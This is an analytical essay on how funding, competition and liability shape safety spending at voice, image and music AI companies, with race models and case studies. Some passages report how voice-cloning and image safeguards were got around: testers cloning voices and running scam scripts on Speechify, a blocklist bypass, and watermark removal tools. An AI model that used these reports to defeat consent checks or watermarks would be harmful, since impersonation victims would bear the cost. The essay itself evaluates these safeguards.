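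The users' data was part of what the buyer wanted. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says it is not selling to a data broker, because the buyer will keep the service running and users need their chat histories to keep using it. The final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

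That exclusion came after public pressure, and adults' private conversations are still being sold. A failed speech company could similarly sell recordings of its customers' voices and the clones made from them. People who upload a recording are trusting both the company they chose and whoever might own it in five years.

Publicly traded AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but private prices had not fallen by early December. Fal, the aggregator, doubled its valuation to $16 billion in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B*), and the ElevenLabs and Higgsfield talks came later. Stanciuc suggests that Anthropic's record $107.3 billion stock market listing, which made its early backers very rich, may have encouraged investors.

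Private valuations often adjust slowly, because a start-up only gets a new price when it sells shares. If ElevenLabs' multiple fell by a quarter, to about 27.5, the company would be worth $19.3 billion on $700 million of ARR. It would have lost value despite adding $100 million of revenue since September. Companies try hard to avoid selling shares below the last price, because doing so often entitles preferred shareholders to extra shares, diluting founders and staff. General labs can also more easily hire researchers whose shares have just lost value.

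## How competition and financing change the incentive to spend on safety

A company that investors value at 37 times its revenue has good reason to avoid anything that slows sales, including many safeguards. If a speech company requires proof of consent before it clones a voice, it turns away fraudsters but also some honest customers who don't want the extra work. Whether it adopts the check anyway depends largely on who pays when someone misuses the product.

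### When a safeguard pays

A company that cares only about money should adopt a safeguard if:

b × H + T > C + G

H is the harm the safeguard prevents in a year, and b is the share of that harm the company would otherwise have paid for through lawsuits, fines or refunds. T is the revenue the company gains because customers trust it more. C is the direct cost, such as staff and software, and G is the growth the company loses.

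Suppose a consent check costs a speech company $10 million a year, $2 million to run and $8 million in lost sales, and prevents $40 million of harm, four times its cost. (These figures are invented.) If the company bears 10% of the harm, the check saves it $4 million, less than its cost, so the company rejects it. If the company bears 30%, the check saves it $12 million and is worth adopting. The break-even share is 25%, assuming the check brings no gain in trust.

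The share probably varies a lot between kinds of harm. Record companies can afford to sue, and an insurer will complain to its supplier if its AI telephone agent misquotes a policy. But a man who sends money to a scammer using a clone of his daughter's voice may never find out which company's model produced it.

### What a high multiple changes

Buyers in ElevenLabs' September tender offer paid about 37 times annual recurring revenue (ARR). At that multiple, losing $8 million of ARR lowers a company's paper valuation by about $296 million. Avoiding $12 million of damages adds much less, because investors tend to treat a legal bill as a one-off cost. Managers who care mainly about the next funding round may therefore reject a safety check that would save more cash than it costs.

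A valuation based on a revenue multiple also leaves out costs. A company that spends $2 million on moderators loses only that $2 million, but a sign-up step that loses $2 million of ARR lowers its valuation by $74 million. A company in this position should prefer safeguards that customers don't notice, such as scanning finished audio, to ones that inconvenience them.

The same multiple magnifies the loss from a scandal that drives customers away. If ElevenLabs lost a tenth of its $600 million ARR, its valuation would fall by about $2.2 billion. The check would then be worth its $296 million cost if it lowered the chance of such a scandal by at least 13 percentage points. The multiple doesn't affect that threshold, which is $8 million divided by $60 million. But investors would probably also pay a lower multiple for a company in trouble. If the multiple fell from 37 to 30, the total loss would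 be $6 billion, and lowering the chance of a scandal by 5 percentage points would be enough to justify the check.

A high multiple therefore discourages spending on safeguards that mainly protect strangers, but not necessarily on those that keep customers. Both are easier to neglect because lost sales appear in the next quarter's figures, while a scandal may come years later, after staff and early investors have sold some of their shares. Still, $296 million is only 1.3% of ElevenLabs' $22 billion valuation, so a board that wanted the check could afford it.

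Udio is an example of lost growth. WBUR (2026) reported that frustrated users left in large numbers after Udio's settlement with Universal ended downloads. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that this left Suno as the only major song generator whose users could own their songs and use them commercially. Udio's restriction protected record companies rather than fraud victims, but any safeguard that customers dislike can help a competitor in the same way.

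### Competitors and the race to the bottom

The growth a company loses by adopting a safety measure depends on whether its competitors adopt it too. Suppose two speech companies are considering the hypothetical consent check, and each bears 10% of the harm. If only one adopts it, that company loses $7 million in sales to the other and $1 million from people who give up on cloning voices. If both adopt it, each loses only the $1 million.

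| | B adopts the check | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the check** | Each gains $1 million | A loses $6 million, B gains $7 million |
| **A doesn't** | A gains $7 million, B loses $6 million | No change |

Both companies would be better off if both adopted the check, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

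- more trust that others will cooperate
- more to gain if everyone cooperates
- less to lose if others don't
- less to gain by taking advantage of those who do
- more to lose if nobody does

In this example, trusting B isn't enough to make A adopt the check, because refusing is worth $6 million more to A even if A is certain that B will adopt it. A fine of more than $6 million a year for companies without a check would lead both to adopt one.

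Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, ask why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI customers can seldom judge how safe a model is, and many of the harms fall on other people. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to very large harms. Suno could in theory owe $9 billion in the labels' second case, but its shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, which was $5.4 billion in June.

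The paper assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though it notes there may be none. Speech models can lose first place within weeks and still have plenty of customers, so a company that spends an extra month on testing may not lose much. The analysis also mostly treats cooperation as a single yes-or-no decision. Companies that compete for years can respond when a competitor drops a safeguard, which should make cooperation easier.

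Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how far a race might go. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

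Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

At this point, taking slightly less care stops being worthwhile because the better chance of beating the other teams no longer makes up for the greater risk of disaster if the team wins. With µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0% and 60%.

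If every team knows every other team's capability, the probability rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, so its safety level is the gap to second place divided by enmity. Public leaderboards give AI companies similar information about each other. In summer 2026, only two Elo points separated the top two speech models. Under these assumptions, a leader with such a small advantage would take almost no precautions.

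But speech is not a winner-takes-all market, and a fraud committed with one company's voices doesn't ruin everyone else, so the model's percentages don't apply to these companies. The model still gives a reason to expect less care when competitors are close. Extra teams can even reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because they make a weak team that took big risks less likely to win.

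Information is harmful in only some recent models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a safe pace, presumably because they can't tell when a rival speeds up. It also cites a finding that splitting an industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two evenly matched companies that can both decide to pause without government intervention, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. If their technology is too far ahead of what safety research can handle, they race instead. A fraud committed with a cloned voice costs the industry very little, so speech companies have less reason to pause together.

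### When two companies share responsibility

Many products combine the work of two companies, and each may leave safety to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can make the product safer, at a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. The two companies share the revenue, which equals the product's final safety level in the simplest version of the model.

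If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the adapting company, but not the general developer, to make sure the product reaches 0.49. This looks harmless because the product is already safer than that. But the general developer can now stop spending on safety, knowing that the adapting company must make up the difference:

| | No rule | Adapting company must reach 0.49 |
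|---|---|---|
| Safety added by general developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by adapting company | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| General developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Adapting company's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 |

Safety falls only slightly, but the adapting company loses nearly all its profit. Rules for both companies work much better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome from the start, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

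The model fits ElevenLabs' telephone agents, which mostly run on other companies' language models. It doesn't fit ElevenLabs' speech models, Midjourney's image models or Suno's music models, because those companies train their own. Black Forest Labs can be in the general developer's position when another company builds an app on FLUX. A weak rule that covered only the app could then give Black Forest Labs a reason to spend less on safety.

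*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no backfiring in a model where several competing companies adapt the same AI. Competition generally made them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. But more intense competition could reduce safety spending by shrinking the profits that made it worthwhile. The supplier of the underlying AI sometimes spent too little on safety because it received only part of the benefit.

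Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the adapting company money. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking has an obvious reason to fix it, but would have much less reason to prevent harm to someone who never dealt with the agency. This difference may explain why some models predict that competition improves safety and others predict that it makes safety worse.

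### Customers and insurers who reward safety

Business customers may pay enough extra for a product they trust to make safety spending worthwhile. A speech company that bears 10% of the harm would need $6 million of extra revenue to justify the hypothetical consent check. ElevenLabs's enterprise revenue was running at roughly $330 million a year in September, so a 2% increase in those sales would be enough.

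In February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced an insurance policy for its voice agents that covers mistakes such as giving a customer incorrect information. To qualify, the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, under a certification scheme run by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. ElevenLabs says the test scenarios come from documented failures, including invented answers and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI reads. It also says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to their own certificates, and one customer got its certificate in four weeks.

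An insurer pays when safeguards fail, so it has a strong reason to insist on good ones. ElevenLabs uses the certificate to attract cautious customers. But the insurance it describes covers businesses whose AI agents make mistakes, not people whose voices a stranger has cloned.

Companies can also sell features that depend on artists' consent. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes Suno's recent deals as the start of features built around particular artists, who can choose whether to take part and get paid if they do. Sacra notes that ElevenLabs' licensed music data may limit variety but reduces legal risk.

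A narrow product should also be easier to protect from misuse. A speech company can concentrate on a few problems, such as fraud and impersonation, while a general lab also has to worry about malware and biological weapons. But limits on voice cloning restrict one of a speech company's main products, whereas a general lab can leave that feature out. OpenAI previewed a voice-cloning model in March 2024 but held back its general release because of the risk of misuse, and it could still make money from ChatGPT.

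### What investors ask

Investors could insist on safeguards before they invest. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that due diligence, the investigation investors make before a deal, rewards companies that offer good returns at low risk. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) describes questions that researchers adapted for investors and tested with them in workshops. One question is whether a company has a clear process for reporting serious AI incidents to outsiders such as regulators. The question bank shows that investors have suitable questions to ask, but not how often they ask them or refuse to invest because of the answers.

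Investors who judge AI companies like ordinary software companies may also impose deadlines and targets that undermine sound development, according to *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which is based on interviews with AI entrepreneurs. Some founders turned down investors whose goals conflicted with their own, and one said that investors were so interested in AI that "they find you". The most sought-after specialists of 2026 probably have at least as much freedom to choose their investors.

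Suno's investors have been unusually open about risk, but the risk they discussed was copyright, not misuse. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno could get sued by the record business* reports that Antonio Rodriguez of Matrix Partners, an early investor, told Rolling Stone that possible lawsuits were "the risk we had to underwrite". He had evidently considered that risk and still thought the investment was worth making.

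Menlo Ventures has said less about the lawsuits. Its *The Future of Music Is Participatory* (2025), which announced the firm's first investment in Suno, says that generative models are "unlocking music creation for regular people". When Lazarus asked about a possible defeat in court, Menlo's Amy Wu Martin said only, "There's just a lot of conversations in the works." Her answer doesn't show how Menlo judged the lawsuits, though the firm may have examined them carefully in private.

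Suno's valuation more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026, although the record companies had just tried to expand their lawsuit. Investors may have paid less than they would have without the lawsuits, but the chance of very large damages did not stop them from investing. Victims of impersonation seldom have a record company's legal resources, so the risk of harming them is even less likely to deter investors.

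### Three predictions

If these incentives matter, venture-backed specialists should protect people from misuse less than self-financed ones do, because lost sales also lower their valuation in the next funding round. They should be least willing to adopt safeguards that inconvenience customers. Midjourney, which is self-financed, should therefore be stricter than venture-backed image companies such as Black Forest Labs. The comparison is weak because few specialists finance themselves, and because Midjourney depends on subscribers' payments and may also be reluctant to annoy them.

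Specialists are likely to protect people less than general labs, which have other products to sell and more to lose from a scandal. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a further reason, using a mathematical model in which an established company must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to avoid damage to its reputation. Because safety and performance partly conflict, the newcomer can match the established company's performance with less data, and needs only a limited amount even if the established company has unlimited data. But ElevenLabs is already one of the best-known speech companies, so it may have as much reputation to protect in that market as Google does. If its voice-cloning checks are stricter than those of general labs, that would count against the prediction.

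Consumer products probably have weaker protection than enterprise products, because businesses ask more questions before they buy and can demand compensation when something goes wrong. The fairest test is to compare one company's consumer and enterprise plans, which share the same investors and technology. If ElevenLabs makes an individual subscriber and a bank pass the same consent check, the difference in incentives hasn't affected that safeguard.

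## Which safeguards specialists use and how well they work

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone, with different consent checks. A professional clone takes at least 30 minutes of recordings, and the customer has to pass a voice test, according to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*. An instant clone takes one to five minutes of audio, and the customer only has to confirm that they have the right and the consent to copy the voice. Impersonators often have just a short recording of the victim, so they are more likely to want the instant clone, which has the weaker check.

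### One cloning request from start to finish

A speech company's first safeguard against a customer cloning, say, a neighbour's voice is to find out who the customer is. A verified name or payment card deters casual abuse and gives the police a lead, but a professional criminal may use someone else's details.

Companies have long known that they could check users and their requests more closely. In early 2023, 4chan users made cloned celebrity voices read racist material with ElevenLabs' trial version. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that ElevenLabs considered asking for payment details or full identification, and checking every cloning request by hand. Today, ElevenLabs' *Safety* page says the company vets customers when they sign up, but doesn't explain how.

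Next comes proof that the neighbour agreed. The weakest version is a box to tick. ElevenLabs' professional clones use a stronger one, Voice CAPTCHA, which compares the uploaded voice with a live recording of the customer reading a newly generated script (ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026)). Speaker-recognition systems usually turn each recording into a list of numbers and measure how similar the two lists are:

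similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a result near 1 means the voices probably match. The company sets a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. A high threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away honest customers who have a cold or a cheap microphone. A live test also excludes some of the people who need cloning most, because people who can no longer speak can't read a script aloud. ElevenLabs promotes its technology as a way to give these people a voice again.

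A blocklist protects famous people even if the consent check fails. ElevenLabs screens uploaded samples against its "No Go Voices", which include public officials, election candidates and celebrities. Such a list doesn't protect private individuals, because no company could include everyone. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan described a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives.

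The company can also screen the words that the customer wants the clone to speak. ElevenLabs' automated systems can block some material before generating it and send other clips to human reviewers. Fraud is hard to catch this way because it is rare and sounds ordinary. A plea for bail money, for example, could be a line from a radio play. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million requests are fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest requests. It would catch 90 frauds but also flag about 10,000 honest requests, so fewer than one flagged request in 100 would be fraud.

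A watermark can show where a clip came from even if it gets past other safeguards. In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's inaudible watermark, to its audio. Fletcher, writing for the company in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says the mark survives trimming, compression and speed changes, and adds no delay. Anyone can check a clip with a free detector.

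Longer clips are easier to identify. In a simple watermark, each slice of sound carries a faint signal of size s against random noise of size 1. Over n slices, the ratio of signal to noise is:

strength = s × √n

A clip four times as long is therefore twice as distinct from unmarked audio.

The victim of a telephone scam is unlikely to run a detector during the call. An AI-generated clip could also lack ElevenLabs' watermark because it came from another company's model or because ElevenLabs generated it before June 2026, when none of the company's audio carried the watermark (ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*).

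ElevenLabs can also trace a clip to the account that made it and then ban the customer or contact the police. Tracing helps only after the clip is out, and it can identify the customer only as well as the identity check did. If the clip is on a social network, the network has to remove it, but if it was used in a telephone call, there is nothing to remove. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that in September 2026 YouTube added voice matching to the system that finds AI imitations of its creators.

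ElevenLabs stresses that these layers overlap, so that others remain if someone gets past one of them. How much they overlap depends on the misuse:

| Misuse | Live consent test | Blocked voices | Text screening | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president tells people not to vote | Should stop it | Should stop it | May miss it | Helps journalists find the source |
| A grandchild asks for bail money | Should stop it | No help | May catch it | No help during the call |
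| An actor's voice in an explicit scene | Should stop it | Helps only if the actor is on the list | May catch it | Supports a request for removal |

To illustrate with invented rates, if the consent test, the blocklist and the text filter each missed 20% of attempts, independently of each other, 0.8% of attempts would get past all three. The blocklist doesn't cover a private person's voice, such as a grandchild's, so 4% would get through. If the consent test is also just a box to tick, only the text filter remains, and 20% would get through. A private person copied with an instant clone therefore gets much less protection than a list of the company's safeguards suggests.

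### Google's rules for its 2026 speech models

Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models, released in September, can copy a voice from a 30-second sample. Google requires developers to get the speaker's consent first, Deutscher reports. It also puts SynthID in the audio and attaches a C2PA record to every file. (C2PA is an industry standard for signed metadata that shows when someone made a file and whether anyone has changed it since.)

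| Product | Audio needed | Consent | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.8 speech models | 30 seconds | Developer must obtain it | SynthID and C2PA |
| ElevenLabs instant clone | 1 to 5 minutes | Customer confirms it | SynthID, in stages from June 2026 |
| ElevenLabs professional clone | 30 minutes or more | Live recording must match the sample | SynthID, in stages from June 2026 |

Google's consent rule may not be stricter than the one ElevenLabs applies to instant voice cloning. Google DeepMind advertises a "secure, consent-based workflow", but this could mean that developers must get the speaker's permission without Google checking that they did. An earlier Google product, Chirp 3, required a recording of the speaker giving permission. If Gemini 3.8 does the same, its check falls between ElevenLabs' two checks in strictness.

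Google was clearly ahead of ElevenLabs on watermarking. It was already watermarking speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in April, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*. ElevenLabs began two months later, with free users and a few paid features, and planned to cover all its plans and audio products during July. It used technology from Google, one of its main competitors, so a specialist doesn't have to invent every safeguard itself. The watermarking adds no delay for customers and doesn't reduce sound quality.

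### Tests of voice-cloning products

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, all from specialists. Its researchers took existing recordings of an employee and tried to clone the voice with each product (IT Brew (2025)). They concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

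| Product | Name and email enough for an account? | Consent check in 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | No | Confirmation by the customer | Watermark and public detector from June 2026 |
| Speechify | Yes | Confirmation by the customer | Script reading by July 2026, which testers found ineffective |
| PlayHT | Yes | Confirmation by the customer | Meta bought the company in July 2025 |
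| Lovo | Yes | Confirmation by the customer | Unknown |
| Descript | Yes | Recorded consent statement | Unknown |
| Resemble AI | No | Live recording | Unknown |

Consumer Reports tested whether someone could copy an ordinary person's voice without proving consent. Claburn lists four products that asked only for a name and an email address to create an account. The researchers also got around the checks at Descript and Resemble AI, though NBC Miami describes Descript's as somewhat effective. The results don't show how well the companies blocked famous voices or traced misuse afterwards.

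A 2026 test covered more of the steps but only one company, Speechify. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of two people, one of them a public figure who had given no licence. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, then complained about Speechify to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

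The students then entered scripts based on known scams, including a delivery fee, a tax demand, a boss's request for gift cards and a grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail. Speechify generated audio for all of them, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). They found no identity check, no blocked voices and no working filter for fraudulent text. Speechify asked for a script reading and a ticked box, but neither established that the speaker had agreed.

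The group wrote the complaint to persuade regulators to act, so it presents only the case against Speechify. It also doesn't say how many scripts the students tried in total. But even a few successes show that nothing reliably stopped well-known scams. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually at $228, so one successful bail call would pay for almost 22 years of the service.

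That summer Speechify also had the top-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' speech leaderboard, which takes no account of protection against cloning.

In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, which makes video tools. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone forbidden voices it had detected, what share it had stopped in real time and how many fraudsters it had banned. ElevenLabs' safety and election pages list safeguards but give none of these numbers, so a reader can't tell what share of attempts the blocklist stops.

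### Pictures, video and songs

An image company can't ask for a live recording that matches the request, because users can generate pictures of many people by typing a name, without uploading anything. The company can refuse certain names, check uploaded photographs and scan the finished picture before showing it. These checks can catch a famous face or nudity, but they may miss a harmless-looking picture of a flood that never happened.

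Marking therefore matters more for pictures. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested how common it was among 50 popular image systems. They made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was neutral ("A PhD student") and the other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht. They then searched the files for metadata, watermarks and digital fingerprints, and read each company's documentation and any public code.

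Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used machine-readable marks, and five of those marked only some of their images. These marks were much more common among companies that ran their own models, eight out of ten of which used them. Nine systems (18%) had visible labels, but five of those let users remove the label, sometimes for a fee, so only four (8%) had visible labels without offering a way to remove them.

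The kind of mark also matters. Midjourney and xAI used ordinary metadata, which is easily lost and which social networks often strip from shared pictures. Runway and ChatGPT used C2PA, whose signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, though the record can still be lost. Google combined metadata with a watermark in the picture itself. The researchers could search only for watermarks with a public detector, so they may have missed others.

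Video developers have to protect both a person's face and their voice. OpenAI's Sora app asked people to record themselves before other users could put them in a video, much like a voice consent test. But a video can show a recognisable person without that feature, so OpenAI still needed to block names and check the finished video.

Music companies can use a service such as Audible Magic to catch uploaded copies of existing tracks. It's much less useful against a new song in a famous singer's voice, because there is no earlier recording to match it against.

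### Open weights

A company that runs its own model can ban a user, quickly improve a filter or switch off a feature. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines. Only safeguards applied before release still affect those copies, such as removing abusive images from the training data or training the model to refuse some requests. Even these may not last, because other developers can retrain the model.

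Rijsbosch and colleagues found that marking is easily lost. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used an open-source watermarking library with some of their models. But of the ten systems they tested on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, eight produced unmarked pictures, including a popular FLUX model from Black Forest Labs. If the software around a model adds the watermark, whoever runs the model can remove that software.

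Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) provides example code for a "voice consent gate". The program generates a new sentence stating consent and allows cloning only after checking that the speaker has said it. Developers can add the gate to an open model with little effort, but dishonest ones can leave it out, so it mostly prevents careless misuse.

### Midjourney's transparency score

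Outsiders can test a company's finished pictures, but they need its help to learn how it trains and monitors its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about data, computing, risks and use. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

Midjourney was the only company on the list that specializes in making images, speech, video or music, so its score can't represent the other specialists. The score also measures disclosure rather than safety, and a company may have good filters without disclosing them. Most of the 13 developers prepared their own reports for the index, but the researchers collected the information on six, including Midjourney and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of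 the gap reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

The researchers found little market pressure for openness. Large labs such as Google and OpenAI scored in the middle, which was high enough to avoid embarrassment. They had no evident reason to aim higher.

### The Biden robocall, Grok and Sora

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The security firm Pindrop cleaned up a recording, and ElevenLabs' detector rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' own technology (Fortune (2024)). ElevenLabs banned the account. A New Orleans magician told NBC News that a political consultant had paid him to make the clip, and that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

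ElevenLabs then introduced its blocklist, but a reporter soon found it easy to get around, according to 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. The company says it has kept improving the list. For the 2026 elections, it also agreed to train Brazilian fact-checkers to use its detector.

Not all of its competitors did the same. In July 2026, two and a half years after the robocall, the students testing Speechify cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read the robocall's original message. A safeguard at one company may do little to protect the public if customers can switch to another.

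ElevenLabs also handled at least one less famous victim's case badly. In 2023 the voice actor Allegra Clark found a clone of her voice in a sexually explicit scene. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) describes the company's response as unsatisfactory.

General labs have had larger failures. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, most of them women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the tool had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Roughly 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The total includes images of people who didn't object and people who don't exist, so the number of victims is unknown.

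On 9 January, xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. It did not block edits that put real people in revealing clothes until several days later, as regulators in several countries opened investigations. Grok ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could have blocked these edits from the start.

OpenAI's Sora let living people decide who could use their likeness but allowed videos of historical figures without such consent. Users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of him at his family's request. The actor Bryan Cranston also found his voice and likeness used in Sora videos without his permission, and OpenAI promised stronger protection. Sora videos carried a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, but tools for removing the watermark appeared within days.

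In all three cases, the company tightened its rules after a public complaint. The cases differed in scale largely because of how the content was distributed. The robocall required a short clip and someone to send it, while Grok could post an altered photograph directly under the original on a large social network. A specialist without a social network is less likely to cause harm that fast, even if its filters are weak.

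### Certificates and insurance for voice agents

ElevenLabs got insurance for its voice agents by meeting AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The underwriting company's founders include Rune Kvist, who joined Anthropic in 2022, and a former chief operating officer of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) reports that the standard combines existing ones, such as the US government's risk framework and a catalogue of known attacks on AI, with auditable safeguards for agents. According to ElevenLabs, researchers from MIT, Stanford and the research organisation MITRE helped develop it.

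Insurers have to estimate how often an agent will make an expensive mistake, and they can use figures from the certification tests to do so. In another invented example, better safeguards lower the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 2% to 1%, so the insurer expects to save $10,000 a year and can charge less. The certifier earns money from customers who want to pass, but an insurer that trusts a lenient certificate has to pay the claims.

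ElevenLabs announced how many tests its agents went through, but not the share they passed or the policy's maximum payout. Besides invented answers, the standard addresses unauthorised actions, leaked data and security flaws, all of which would matter to a bank.

### How the predictions did

The prediction that self-financed specialists protect people better than venture-backed ones remains nearly untested, because the record includes only one self-financed company, Midjourney. Its safeguards give the prediction little support. Midjourney marked its pictures with ordinary metadata, as the venture-backed Ideogram did, while venture-backed Runway used the stronger C2PA standard. Midjourney did better than the unmarked FLUX system on Hugging Face, but that difference comes more from FLUX's open weights than from financing. Midjourney also blocked pictures of Biden and Trump before the 2024 election,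 which must have annoyed some subscribers.

The evidence better fits the expectation that companies would avoid inconveniencing customers. Eight of the ten image companies with their own models used invisible marks, and only two used visible labels. ElevenLabs likewise adopted an inaudible watermark but kept its live consent test for professional clones. But ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI also left out visible labels. Reluctance to annoy customers seems common across the industry, so this evidence can't show that venture capital makes it worse.

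The case for general labs being safer than specialists rests mainly on Google, which marked its speech earlier than ElevenLabs and apparently has much stricter rules than Speechify. In the image test, all three general labs that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with four of six specialists. These counts leave out Adobe, which is neither, and include Leonardo.Ai, which Canva owns. The difference could be chance, since if two of the nine companies lacked marks at random, both would be specialists 42% of the time. Consumer Reports and the Speechify testers didn't examine any general lab, so Google and ElevenLabs haven't been through the same independent test.

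Grok and Sora also count against this prediction. xAI and OpenAI both depended on outside investors, whereas Google could pay for its models from existing profits. Pressure to grow might therefore explain the record better than whether a company is a general lab or a specialist. With only three general labs to compare, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

The transparency index partly supports the expectation that enterprise products would have better protection than consumer ones. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, but Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored in the middle. ElevenLabs' insurance and certificate are also for businesses. But its published consent rules depend on the type of clone, so a bank and a private subscriber who want the same clone apparently face the same check. Judged by the test set out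 for that safeguard, the different incentives for enterprise and consumer products have had no visible effect. Testers could clone voices more freely in Speechify's Studio, which the company sells to creators and businesses, than in its ordinary app.

Company size and product type confound all of these comparisons. Google is far larger than ElevenLabs and can afford more safety staff, but it also has more users who might misuse its tools. Voice cloning carries different risks from image generation, and journalists are more likely to test a famous product than an obscure one. If Google, ElevenLabs and Speechify all answered Hassan's question about what share of forbidden clones they stop, at least one comparison would use the same measure for each company.

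## Which laws reach specialist developers

The best-known American AI safety laws wouldn't require ElevenLabs or Speechify to answer Hassan's question, because they cover models trained with enormous computing power, and speech models are small. Other laws apply based on whether a model can do many different things, or on what people make with it. A company that clones voices can therefore be exempt from the strictest rules and still have to mark the clips it generates.

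### Laws based on computing power and revenue

California's SB 53 (2025) covers foundation models that are "designed for generality of output" and whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), counting later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

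New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning serious dangers specific to the most advanced models.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
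|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
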